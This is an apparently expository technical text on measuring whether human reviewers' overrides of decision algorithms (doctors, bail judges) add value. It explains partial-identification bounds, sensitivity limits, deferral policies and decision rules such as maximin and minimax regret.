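Exact matching soon leaves too few similar cases to compare. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the emergency data and grouped 2,893 of the patients by the nine inputs. This gave 669 groups with identical records, most containing only a handful of people. These groups are enough to show that doctors add something on average, but not to identify the patients for whom they do.

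Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the requirement that records be identical. They choose a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and divide the cases into groups within which no model in the class can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Formally, a group is indistinguishable if, within it, the covariance between the outcome and the prediction of any model in the class is at most a small number α. Records in a group can differ, as long as the differences don't help those models much in predicting the outcome.

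Within each group, the analyst then fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the human judgment alone. If the covariance between judgments and outcomes in a group is C, the squared error of this prediction is at least 4C² − 2α lower than that of any model in the class. For example, suppose half of the 100 patients in a group are ill, and a doctor flags 35 of the ill ones and 15 of the healthy ones. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Predicting 50% for everybody gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 70% for the flagged patients and 30% for the others gives 0.21. The gain of 0.04 equals 4 × 0.10². If the doctor's judgment has no relation to the outcome in some group, the prediction there does not depend on it.

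#### Chest X-rays

The first test of the method used eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The algorithms had to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 new images. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the ground truth, and three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. Overall, humans and algorithms performed about equally well.

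The eight algorithms all predicted a collapsed lung in 148 of the patients, or 29.6%. The published rates imply that 106 of these had one and 42 did not.

| | Correctly flagged, of 106 | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Right in total, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The paper reports that all three radiologists beat every algorithm in this group on the correlation between prediction and truth. An algorithm that gives everybody the same answer has a correlation of zero by definition. Compared with such an algorithm, two radiologists each classified one more patient correctly, and the third classified nine fewer correctly. The radiologists' judgments still carry information. When Radiologist 1 saw a collapse, 79% of the patients had one, compared with 49% when Radiologist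 1 did not. Using those two rates as predictions would modestly lower the squared error, from 0.203 to 0.187.

The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so they had no facts that the algorithms lacked. They used something in the image that these eight models missed, and a better model might find it too. The comparison may also favor the radiologists, because other radiologists' readings of the same images served as the correct answers. The results were similar for two of the four other conditions studied, and the sample was too small to draw a conclusion about the other two.

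#### Escape rooms and the emergency departments again

The second dataset consists of photographs of groups who had tried an escape room, a game in which people solve puzzles to get out. Other people guessed from the photographs which groups had succeeded. The models used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A model built from decision trees up to five levels deep was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. The cases fell into three subsets that no such tree could usefully split further, and in all three the human guesses still helped to predict success.

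For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues considered every decision tree up to three levels deep, and let the trees use the Glasgow-Blatchford score as well as its inputs. This sorted more than 5,000 possible combinations of characteristics into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added predictive information. The result depends on the class of models, since a richer class might separate patients within a group by the same recorded characteristics the doctors had noticed. To show that reviewers know unrecorded facts, an analyst needs identical records or a very rich class, but a simpler class can be enough to improve the model in use. All of these methods assume, like the swap test, that predictions do not influence outcomes.

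### Does the reviewer know more than the adviser?

Showing that a reviewer knows something is easier than showing that she knows more than her adviser. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, the source of the earlier example of a log consistent with two opposite explanations, examines when, if ever, an outside observer could tell whether she knows more.

In the model, a decision maker and an adviser repeatedly face the same choice. One has all the other's information plus something extra that leads to better choices. The observer sees the decision, the recommendation and the outcome of the option taken, but never that of the option rejected. A scoring test gives each round a number by a fixed rule and picks a winner from the average. Both parties care only about being picked, so they may deliberately choose badly if that wins the test.

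If both parties choose at the same moment, a scoring test can identify the better-informed one. With two options, the decision maker gains the value of her outcome when the choices match and loses it when they differ. She does best by choosing the better option less often than the worse one, because she loses more from a mismatch there, and her choices then reveal what she knows. This behavior lowers welfare. If one option is worth 9, the other is worth 1 and everybody knows it, she picks the better one only 10% of the time. The paper proves that with two options no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the achievable welfare, and a coin toss already guarantees half.

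If one party moves before the other, as when an algorithm recommends and a doctor then decides, no scoring test works in general. The score would have to favour different parties depending on which option was better, and the observer can't tell which was better from the one outcome they see.

Bail comes close to an exception. A test exists when one option has a known result and the advice comes before the decision. Detention could be that option, since a detained defendant cannot miss court. The judge would score zero for each detention. For each release, she would score the amount by which the algorithm's advice turned out worse than the alternative. A better-informed judge would score highest by releasing exactly the people the algorithm misjudged, including those it wrongly rated safe, and detaining everyone else, which no court could want.

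The theorem covers only tests that average a fixed score. Another design for simultaneous choices holds the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and rewards good outcomes in the other rounds. This recovers nearly all the welfare. The model also doesn't give the observer randomly assigned reviewers or a limit such as Λ, so the result doesn't contradict studies that rely on them.

### Asking for forecasts

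The impossibility depends on the two parties communicating only through their choices. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* shows that it disappears if each party must also forecast the outcome of the option the decision maker takes. The observer can check these forecasts because that outcome actually happens, and picks whoever has the smaller average squared error, which an honest forecast minimises.

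In the earlier bail example, 80% of the released defendants appeared in court. If the judge knew more than the adviser, she would have forecast 80% for them, and the adviser, who could not separate them from riskier people, would have forecast 60%. Her mean squared error would be 0.16 and his 0.20. If the adviser knew more, both would have forecast 80%, and their errors would be equal. His extra knowledge would concern the people she detained, so no outcome could confirm it. The tie would show that he knew more only if the observer already knew that one of them was better informed.

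An algorithm that produces risk scores already makes forecasts, so an organisation only has to collect the reviewers' forecasts. Suppose the hospital's doctors had rated every patient's risk before deciding, high for the frail and low for the robust. The 800 patients sent home all received the same decision, so the decision cannot distort a comparison among them. Pairing the 160 frail patients with 160 robust ones would give about 90 pairs in which the ratings were right and 10 in which they were wrong. By this measure the doctors would be expert judges of risk, even though their overrides looked worse than guesswork, at 28 to 48.

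The ratings would also supply the missing frailty column, provided they are honest and reflect everything relevant the doctors saw. But a doctor who has decided to keep a patient has a reason to rate the patient's risk as high, and because the patient isn't sent home, there will be no outcome to check the rating against.

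## How wide are the bounds in practice?

When doctors act on facts missing from the record, a hospital can only estimate the value of their overrides as a range, and a very wide range is of little use. An analyst can work out most of the range's width from a few numbers in the log and a chosen Λ, before looking at the outcomes of the overridden cases.

### What sets the width

In the hospital, the width is the number of overrides multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest deterioration rates that the kept patients could have had at home. With no assumption, that gap is always 100 percentage points. Once the analyst sets a Λ, the width also depends on how often cases go badly when doctors follow the algorithm. For 200 overrides, the formula for q gives these widths:

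| Rate of bad outcomes when doctors follow the algorithm | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 15 | 27 | 200 |
| 30% | 50 | 90 | 133 | 200 |
| 50% | 67 | 100 | 133 | 200 |

At Λ = 2 and a rate of 30%, between 30 and 120 of the kept patients would have deteriorated at home, a range of 90 cases. At a rate of 5%, between 5 and 20 would have, a range of only 15, because doubling or halving a small rate changes few cases. The width grows in proportion to the rate until the rate reaches 1/(Λ + 1), then stays at 1 − 1/Λ of the overrides until the rate passes Λ/(Λ + 1). At Λ = 2, those two rates are one-third and two-thirds, and the range is never more than half as wide as the no-assumption range.

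Rare outcomes narrow the range but don't make it more conclusive. Suppose 5% of discharged patients and 3.3% of the 200 kept patients deteriorated. The breakdown value is 1.5, the same as in the original hospital, where the rates were 30% and 20%. At Λ = 2, the override value is between −2 and +13, which still includes zero.

The width also depends on how many overrides leave the outcome the analyst needs unobserved. All of the hospital's overrides do. In Dane County, only 70 of the 232 overrides did when the judge had seen the PSA's recommendation, so the range for the net number of mistakes was 140 cases wide, or 14.8% of the cases. If all 232 had, the range would have been 464 cases wide.

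In the other half of that trial, where the judge did not see the recommendation, 89 of 284 overrides hid the outcome. That half alone would give a range 18.9 percentage points wide. But the formula in Ben-Michael and colleagues uses both halves and gives the same width whether the analyst compares the PSA with a judge who saw it or with one who did not, so both ranges are at most 14.8 points wide. This limit is also the same for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, because without a Λ the rate of bad outcomes affects where the range lies but not the limit on its width.

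Recorded features can narrow the trial's range further, but not the no-assumption range from a single log. If the judge released more young people after seeing the PSA and more older people without it, an analyst who splits the cases by age can use whichever half of the trial gives the tighter limit for each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this makes estimation harder. The analyst has to estimate which half to use for each type of case, and systematic errors in that choice bias the bounds.

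### Chance and subgroups

Sampling error adds to these widths. For a 95% interval, Ben-Michael and colleagues extend each end of the range by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The true value cannot be close to both ends of a wide range, so in practice sampling error can make the interval miss it on only one side.

In the hospital at Λ = 2, allowing for sampling error widens the range of −10 to +80 by about a quarter, to about −20 to +94. If the hospital has four wards of 250 patients with identical rates, each ward's range is −2.5 to +20, the same width per patient as before. Allowing for sampling error widens that range by about half, to about −7 to +27, because chance accounts for a larger share of the interval in smaller groups.

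*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) separated the two sources of width by simulating groups of different sizes. There, the log shows an outcome only for people whom the existing policy selected. Groups with lower selection rates had wider ranges regardless of how much data there was. Smaller groups had wider confidence intervals around each end of the range. One group with 8% of the cases had a tighter range than the whole population, because the existing policy had selected 65% of that group, compared with 50% of people overall.

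The Dane County results were ambiguous for white arrestees (53% of the cases) as well as for women (21%), so group size does not fully explain the ambiguity.

### Comparing two policies directly

Analysts greatly overstate the uncertainty about whether an algorithm alone would do better than the people who now decide if they put a range on each one's accuracy and then subtract.

The Dane County counts for new crimes show why. The judge who saw the PSA released 705 people on signature and was right about the 503 who did not offend. Any number of the 243 cash bail decisions could also have been right, so the judge made between 503 and 746 correct decisions. Suppose, as before, that 46 of the 162 people released against the PSA's advice offended. The PSA was then right in 433 of the cases with known outcomes and could have been right in any number of the other 243, for a total between 433 and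 676. Subtracting the PSA's range from the judge's puts the judge's advantage between −173 and +313 correct decisions.

But in 173 of those 243 cases, the PSA had also recommended cash bail. The lower end of −173 requires the judge to be wrong about all 173 people and the PSA to be right about them, which is impossible because both chose cash bail. Bounding the difference directly removes these cases and gives the earlier range of 0 to +140.

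Guerdan and colleagues prove a lower bound on this reduction in width. The reduction grows with the uncertainty about cases that neither policy selects. For accuracy, it is at least twice that uncertainty. Here that is 2 × 173 = 346 cases, which is the whole drop in width from 486 to 140. The reduction is also positive for the true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom a policy selects) and the negative predictive value (the share of unselected people without the outcome).

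Cancelling shared uncertainty doesn't narrow the bounds on the difference between two policies' positive predictive values, the share of selected people who have the outcome. The log already has the outcome of every case that both policies select, so the two ranges have no uncertainty in common. Override value, which counts only overridden cases, doesn't need this correction either.

The method works with any assumption that sets a lowest and a highest rate for the hidden outcomes of cases with a given record, including Λ, Rosenbaum's Γ, random assignment of reviewers and no assumption at all. Guerdan and colleagues caution that converting an assumption into two rates can discard some of what it implies, so the final range is not always the narrowest possible. For example, their estimator for the marginal sensitivity model uses Λ times the observed rate as its upper limit and omits the second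 limit in the formula for q, which is tighter when bad outcomes are common.

#### Simulations

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data for which they knew the true difference between the policies. With 20,000 cases per run, the direct range was narrower than the subtracted one for every measure except the positive predictive value, both with a limit on confounding and with random assignment. They also raised Λ until each range included zero and so no longer showed which policy was better. For the true positive rate, the direct range excluded zero up to a Λ of 2.3, while the subtracted range included it at 1.4.

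In small samples, the subtracted range contained the true difference more often than the narrower direct range, because its extra width compensated for errors in estimating the ends. An analyst with few cases therefore gives up some reliability by choosing the direct range. The direct range also failed when the real confounding exceeded the chosen limit, or when reviewers affected outcomes in ways other than through their decisions. When reviewers all decided alike, the range was wider but still correct.

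#### The care programme

One study examined a real decision using about 48,000 synthetic patient records released by other researchers, which preserved the averages and correlations of the original records while protecting privacy. Doctors had used an algorithm's risk score and what they learned from the patient to decide whom to enrol in a programme for people at high risk of illness. The study compared their decisions with enrolling everyone whose predicted cost of care was above a cutoff, which is almost exactly the comparison between an algorithm with overrides and the algorithm alone.

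The doctors had enrolled only about 1% of the patients, so nearly every outcome was missing from the log, and the bounds were uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore built a smaller sample from all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 others chosen at random, which raised the enrolment rate to 18%. They used 40% of this sample to fit the cost prediction and the rest to compare the policies. They appear to have set Λ to 1.2, although the paper uses a different letter for that value.

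The direct range for the difference in negative predictive value excluded zero, in the doctors' favour, for every group except white patients under 65. The subtracted range excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. When the researchers weighted wrongly leaving out a patient ten times as heavily as enrolling one unnecessarily, the direct range also showed that the algorithm alone had the higher expected loss.

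These results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. At a Λ of 1.2, unrecorded facts can raise an average patient's chance of enrolment only from 18% to about 21%. That is a tight limit, because doctors can learn unrecorded facts by talking to their patients. The sample includes all the enrolled patients but only about one in 24 of the rest, which makes the programme look much less selective than it really is. The cutoff was the 55th percentile of predicted cost, which would enrol nearly half the patients. Guerdan and colleagues say their analysis is not a conclusive assessment of the policies.

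#### When the new policy also sees the missing facts

These bounds assume the new policy uses only recorded facts, so an analyst can run it on past cases and see where it disagrees with the old one. Guerdan and colleagues warn that when the new policy also sees the missing facts, the bounds tend to be "vacuous".

A hospital has this problem if it wants to know whether a better algorithm, which doctors could still override, would improve on the present one. The log doesn't show which of the 1,000 patients the doctors would then keep. If they could have made either decision about any patient, the number of deteriorations under the new arrangement could have been anywhere from 0 to 1,000, compared with the 280 that happened. An old log can therefore help a hospital decide whether to allow overrides at all, but it is little help in predicting the effects of changing the algorithm, the training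 or the reporting rules while doctors can still override.

### Repeated decisions

Doctors usually decide more than once about the same patient. On a ward, a doctor may accept or override a recommendation every morning for a week, and each decision may rest on something nobody recorded.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows with a simple example how quickly the bias builds up. In hospital terms, suppose half of the patients are robust and will recover, and half are frail and will not. Every day a doctor decides whether to give a drug that does nothing. Robust patients get it with a probability of 59% each day and frail ones with a probability of 41%, which corresponds to a Γ of 2, or a Λ of about 1.4 for the first decision. If there is only one day, 59% of the patients who get the drug recover.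 Among patients who get it every day, 85% recover when there are five days and 97% when there are ten. Among those who never get it in ten days, 3% recover. The standard estimate would therefore make a useless drug look highly effective, however many patients the log contains.

The standard method gives each patient a weight for every decision and multiplies the weights, so the limits compound. If Λ is 1.5 for each of five daily decisions, the combined weight can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. In the original hospital log, with one decision per patient, a Λ of 1.5 put the override value between 0 and +50. A Λ of 7.6 would put it between −32 and +142, which is most of the way to the no-assumption range. Namkoong and colleagues do not calculate a range for this situation, and they conclude that such estimates are almost always open to doubt.

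#### One confounded decision

They make progress by assuming that missing facts affect only one decision, at a known step. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives in intensive care, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may influence how soon doctors give antibiotics. They assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

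The simplest bound under this assumption divides the weight of every good outcome by Γ and multiplies the weight of every bad one by Γ. The adjusted weights need not add up to the right total, a fault shared by the early bounds for the marginal sensitivity model. Namkoong and colleagues require the right total and find the worst case by fitting a regression that penalises errors in one direction Γ times as heavily as errors in the other.

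The first test of both bounds used simulated patients, who could receive antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation over at most five steps. It used two rules that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. A second simulation, based on a trial of speech therapies for autistic children who speak little, had two decisions, and missing facts could affect only the second decision.

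| Simulation | Real confounding in the data (Γ) | Γ at which the simple bound can no longer tell which rule is better | The same for the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: antibiotics at the start or not | 5 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| Autism: switching therapy for slow responders or not | 1 (none) | 1.32 | 2.78 |

The sharper bound gave the right answer for sepsis even at the true level of confounding, whereas the simple bound failed at much lower levels. A Γ of 5.6 corresponds to a Λ between 2.4 and 5.6. In another version of the autism simulation, the standard estimate favoured switching therapy, although it was the worse rule. At the true Γ of 2, the sharper bound correctly showed that missing facts could explain the apparent benefit.

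All of these patients were simulated, with confounding at only one step by design. An override log fits that model if doctors use their own judgement on admission and then follow a protocol, but not if they reassess the patient every morning. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method, because the search for the worst case becomes much harder. Even without confounding, sequences longer than about ten steps are a problem, because too few patients in the data received the whole series of treatments that a new rule would choose. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives ranges for decisions that continue indefinitely, but demonstrates them on a gridworld, a toy problem in which a program moves around a grid.

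### Published ranges

The table collects ranges from the studies of decisions covered so far. They measure different things, so their widths are not directly comparable.

| Study | Setting | Assumption | Range | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Dane County bail: all mistakes, judge against PSA | Random choice of when the judge sees the PSA | At most 14.8 points wide | Only for new violent crime |
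| Angelova and colleagues | Bail overrides: share of judges who do worse than the algorithm | None about detained defendants | 0% to 98% | No |
| Angelova and colleagues | The same | Trend among judges holds as far as the most lenient one | At least 87% | Yes |
| Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy | Australian loans: prediction error of a credit score | Unfunded applicants one to two times as likely to default | 0.138 to 0.182 | Not a comparison of policies |
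| Rambachan and Ludwig | New York bail: share of 25 judges who make provable mistakes | Random assignment, and limits on what may affect judges' preferences | At least 20% to 32%, depending on the version | Yes |
| Guerdan and colleagues | Care programme: doctors with an algorithm against the algorithm alone | Λ of 1.2 | Shown only in a chart | Yes, except for white patients under 65 |
| Namkoong and colleagues | Simulated sepsis: antibiotics at the start or not | One confounded decision | Shown only in a chart | Yes, up to a Γ of 5.6 |

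In the two bail studies that compare judges with an algorithm, the overall result was unclear in most cases without assumptions about the people judges did not release. In Dane County, the only clear result for all mistakes combined was for new violent crime, even though the maximum width of the bounds was the same for all three outcomes. Narrow bounds therefore do not guarantee a clear result.

The other clear results needed further assumptions, some much easier to accept than others. The comparison of 62 judges who receive similar cases uses evidence about how the judges differ, while a Λ of 1.2 is only a judgement about the doctors. The invented hospital would have needed a Λ of 3. Two of the three studies that compare people with an algorithm show the ends of their ranges only in charts, so a reader who prefers a different limit has no exact figures to start from.

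Some recent work makes a stronger assumption to get a single value instead of a range. *Triage Score* (2026) estimates the value of decisions by a judge alone, a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone, the same three systems that Ben-Michael and colleagues compare. It assumes that, once an analyst accounts for the record, the recommendation and whether the judge saw it, the judge's decision is unrelated to what the defendant would do. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range for the case where judges see more than the record, but its single values and its methods for measuring sampling error assume that they don't. In the hospital example, that assumption gives 20, as the simple comparison does, but the true value is 60.

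## What should an organisation decide when the range includes both benefit and harm?

When Λ is 3, the invented hospital's override value lies between −20 and +113. Its managers must decide whether doctors may keep overriding the algorithm, and waiting for better evidence leaves the current policy in place. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes three rules for such choices. One is to give every possible value a probability and choose the option with the best expected result. The other two are for people who have no credible probabilities.

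### The best worst case

Under the maximin rule, managers choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Ending overrides makes their value exactly 0, because everyone then follows the algorithm. Allowing them could give −20, so a hospital using this rule should end them.

That answer depends on measuring each option by its gain over the algorithm. The managers could instead count deteriorations. With overrides, 280 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated, and without them between 260 and 393 would have. The worst case is then 280 with overrides and 393 without, so the same rule, log and Λ lead the hospital to keep overrides. Manski defines maximin by the welfare each option produces, not by its gain over another option, so counting deteriorations is closer to his version.

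The answers differ because the log records what happened under the doctors but not what would have happened under the algorithm. Setting the algorithm's value to zero treats its results as known and makes the value of the overrides uncertain instead. Managers who do this would end overrides even if the range ran from −1 to +1,000, because the worst case is below zero.

### The smallest regret

Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option available. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

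| | Regret if overrides cause 20 deteriorations | Regret if they prevent 113 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep overrides | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| End overrides | 0 | 113 | 113 |

The hospital should therefore keep overrides, whichever option the managers use as the zero point. Manski also considers dividing the cases between the two options. Allowing overrides for 85% of patients and following the algorithm for the other 15% would limit the largest regret to 17, whether overrides turn out to help or harm.

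For an all-or-nothing choice, the rule depends only on whether the midpoint of the range, here +47, is above zero. Managers who thought every value in the range equally likely would make the same choice, although the rule is meant for people unwilling to assign probabilities.

An implausible end of the range can also determine the decision. With no limit on how much the missing facts could matter, the largest regret from keeping overrides is the number that ended badly, and the largest regret from ending them is the number that ended well. The rule therefore favours overrides whenever fewer than half ended badly, so it would favour them even if doctors chose patients at random, provided deterioration was rare.

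The largest regret also depends on which options are compared. If the hospital could also keep all 1,000 patients, between 93 and 520 of them would deteriorate at a Λ of 3, and the largest regret from allowing overrides would rise from 20 to 187. The hospital would still prefer overrides to the other two options, but in other problems, adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the rest.

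#### When one error costs more

Managers may consider a deterioration that an override caused worse than one that an override would have prevented. If they count it as w times as bad, the regret is 20w for keeping overrides and 113 for following the algorithm, so they should keep overrides as long as w is below about 5.7. If they divide the patients, a w of 3 raises the share for whom they follow the algorithm from 15% to 35%. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) cites a 2012 article by Tetenov on such asymmetric regret criteria. The weight doesn't affect maximin measured from the algorithm, since any loss is worse than 0.

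Many organisations would instead keep their current practice until the evidence against it is statistically significant. Manski criticises the same convention in medicine. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. He sees no reason why someone concerned with patients' welfare should tolerate one error so much more than the other. A significance test also leaves out the size of the loss from each error, whereas expected regret multiplies the chance of an error by the loss it causes.

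Sampling error can also change the regret calculation. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a 2012 result by Stoye for an estimate that may miss the true effect by up to some limit, even in a very large sample. If that limit is small relative to sampling error, the decision maker should follow the sign of the estimate. If it is larger, minimax regret calls for some randomisation, and if it is large enough, minimax regret calls for ignoring the data.

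### Departing from a baseline only where the gain survives

An organisation can also look for a better rule than either of the two it has. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, start with a baseline, such as the standard of care, and a set of candidate rules that use only the recorded features. For each candidate, they find the weights on the logged outcomes, within the limit Λ, that make it look worst against the baseline. (They write the marginal sensitivity model's limit as Γ.) They choose the candidate with the largest worst-case gain.

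If the baseline is one of the candidates, that gain can't be below zero, because the baseline's gain over itself is zero. The chosen rule should therefore do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, as long as Λ is large enough.

The hospital with a severity score shows how this works. Suppose that 20 of the 40 deteriorations among its kept patients were in the 50 with high scores and 20 in the 150 with low ones. At a Λ of 3, the numbers of deteriorations are:

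| | Doctors decide, as in the log | Everyone goes home | Everyone stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores (250 patients) | 200 | 215 to 228 | 47 to 180 |
| Low scores (750 patients) | 80 | 65 to 105 | 47 to 260 |

The baseline is sending everyone home, as the algorithm recommends. Keeping every patient with a high score would prevent at least 35 deteriorations, so the new rule keeps them. Keeping every patient with a low score could cause up to 195, so the rule sends them home. For patients with high scores, the rule would also prevent at least 20 more deteriorations than the doctors' decisions.

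#### Hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone replacement therapy, where observational data had misled doctors. In the Women's Health Initiative, the observational study suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. Researchers stopped the hormone arm of the parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had risen dangerously.

They trained rules on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was partly artificial because it combined systolic blood pressure with a fixed bonus for treatment, to represent benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They tried different bonus sizes.

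- With a small bonus, standard methods caused harm, while the robust method avoided it but could not improve on treating nobody.
- With a moderate bonus, standard methods still caused harm, and the robust method found a real improvement at moderate values of Λ.
- With a large bonus, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than the standard one.

They also suggest checking the choice of Λ by training a rule at one value and calculating its worst case at higher ones. In the hormone data, a rule trained at 1.05 could do harm if the real limit was 1.1 to 1.2. A rule trained at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding. These values are far below the 3 that the invented hospital needs.

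The bigger difficulty for overrides is that the baseline must be a rule an analyst can apply to the record. "Let the doctor look at the patient" is not such a rule, because it depends on facts the log lacks. In the hospital example, the method would therefore send home all 150 low-scoring patients whom doctors had kept, even though up to 45 of them might have deteriorated at home.

### Learning which cases to leave to people

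Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, add the option of leaving a case to a person. They extend an earlier method from Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, which assumed that the record contained every relevant fact. The computer learns two things together, a router that decides from the record who handles each case and a rule for the cases it handles itself. Training minimises the total of:

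- for cases left to people: the logged outcome, plus the cost of the person's time
- for cases given to the algorithm: the worst average outcome that Λ allows under its rule

In the hospital with a severity score, the algorithm would decide for all the high-scoring patients, because even its worst case of 180 deteriorations is lower than the doctors' 200. The doctors would still decide for the low-scoring patients, since their 80 deteriorations are fewer than the algorithm's worst case of 105. At most 260 patients would then deteriorate, compared with 280 now, if the doctors' time costs nothing extra.

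Gao and Yin also subtract the result of either a fixed baseline rule or the people in the log, and the choice matters as it did for maximin. If the hospital compares against its doctors, it gets the division above. If it compares against sending everybody home, it would end overrides for low scores too, because those overrides might have caused 15 deteriorations. Gao and Yin recommend checking that the final system improves on both baselines. Keeping all the high scorers and sending the others home would pass that check only if the managers could rule out losing the doctors' possible gains, which they cannot.

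Leaving the low scorers to the doctors passes both checks, because it leads to at least 20 fewer deteriorations than now and at least 20 fewer than sending everybody home. Sending the low scorers home fails the comparison with the doctors, because it could lead to 5 more deteriorations than now.

#### The experiments

Gao and Yin give a small example of why the limit on confounding, Λ, matters. Lower scores are better. Treating everybody gives an average of −1, while reviewers who see a hidden fact and usually act on it reach −1.2. Because the reviewers mostly treat those who benefit, the treated cases in the log average −1.6. A method that ignores confounding would take −1.6 as the result of treating everybody and replace the reviewers with that rule. At the correct Λ of 4, the rule's worst case is −1, which is worse than the reviewers' −1.2, so the router leaves the cases to them.

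| Experiment | Cases | Who decides | Λ behind the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Generated | Three simulated people | 12 for each, then 2.7, 12 and 55 |
| Home-equity loans | 10,459 applicants | Three simulated loan officers | 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7 |
| Stroke treatment | 7,288 trial patients | Three simulated doctors | 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7 |
| Labelling sentences as scientific or not | Sentences from scientific texts | Five real annotators | Not set, since deleting some cases created the confounding |

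In the synthetic data, the combined system beat people alone when Λ was set close to its true value, while a robust algorithm on its own almost never did. On the loan and stroke data, the combined system did best when Λ was correct. Setting Λ too high reduced the gain but did not remove it. A version that also chose which person should get each case did better when people differed in skill. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in charts.

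These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about real overrides. Nobody in any experiment saw a recommendation and then rejected it. In three of the four experiments, the simulated people followed the sensitivity model exactly. The stroke outcomes came partly from a model, and the rewards for the annotators' actions were invented.

#### Will people decide as they did before?

Gao and Yin use the logged outcomes to score the cases left to people, which assumes that people will keep deciding as they did in the log. That assumption can easily fail. Doctors who receive only low-scoring patients may become less alert to danger, or may have more time for each one. Staff also leave. The hospital's doctors saw a recommendation when they made their logged decisions, and removing it could change what they do. The Dane County judge departed from the PSA's recommendation more often when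 he or she had not seen it.

Researchers have begun to study people whose decisions change over time, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). Gao and colleagues address a related problem, changes in the cases themselves, by sending people any case unlike those in the log. An organisation that adopts a router should keep logging decisions and compare the new ones with the old.

### Partial measures

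Managers can also restrict overrides for only some types of case. At a Λ of 3, the severity-score hospital's override value is between +15 and +28 for high scores and between −15 and +25 for low scores. Neither range justifies a ban, because both include benefit. The low-score range would exclude benefit only if more than 45 of the 150 kept patients had deteriorated in hospital, and 20 did. With no limit on the missing facts, a range excludes benefit only if every override ended badly, so a ban nearly always rests on an assumption about what reviewers knew.

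Counting the burden of a hospital stay can change this decision. If a stay is a tenth as bad as a deterioration, the ranges become +10 to +23 for high scores and −30 to +10 for low ones. Minimising the largest regret would now end overrides for low scores and keep them for high scores. But a ban on low-score overrides would also cover the patient with nobody at home to give him insulin, so requiring a second doctor's approval may be wiser. Similarly, when the bounds are too wide to justify a compulsory rule, Jin and colleagues suggest letting people choose for themselves, which makes use of what they privately know.

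A trial is most useful for the type of case with the widest range, here the low scores. Its precision depends heavily on how the hospital randomises. The original hospital could let doctors override for a random half of 1,000 patients, which would give an expected estimate of the override value of 60, with a standard error of about 29. If it instead asked doctors for their decisions first and randomised only the 200 patients they wanted to keep, the standard error would be about 13.

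The second design means sending home patients whom a doctor considers unsafe to discharge, which many hospitals would rightly refuse without safeguards. As a safeguard, doctors could exempt any patient for whom they had a decisive reason. Each exemption would widen the range by one case, so exempting 20 patients would still leave it far narrower than the range from the log.

### What a report on override value should state

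The managers can apply any of these rules only if the analyst gives them the right figures. For the original hospital, the analyst's report could fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 of 1,000 cases |
| Overrides whose outcome under the algorithm's recommendation is unseen | 200 of 200 |
| Range with no assumption about the missing facts | −40 to +160 |
| Assumption | Unrecorded facts changed the odds of keeping a patient by at most a factor of 3 |
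| Range under that assumption | −20 to +113 |
| The same range with sampling error (95% interval) | About −29 to +123 |
| Breakdown value | 1.5, or about 1.2 with sampling error |

The share of unseen outcomes shows how much of the result depends on assumptions. Reporting the no-assumption range next to the narrower one lets readers see how much the assumption narrowed it. This matters because stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people will believe, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

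The report should also give the source of the limit, such as interviews with doctors or a sample of charts. The analyst should set the limit before calculating the breakdown value, because someone who already knows that the conclusion fails at 1.5 can get a favourable result by choosing 1.4. Manski lists choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion among the common sources of false certainty in policy research.

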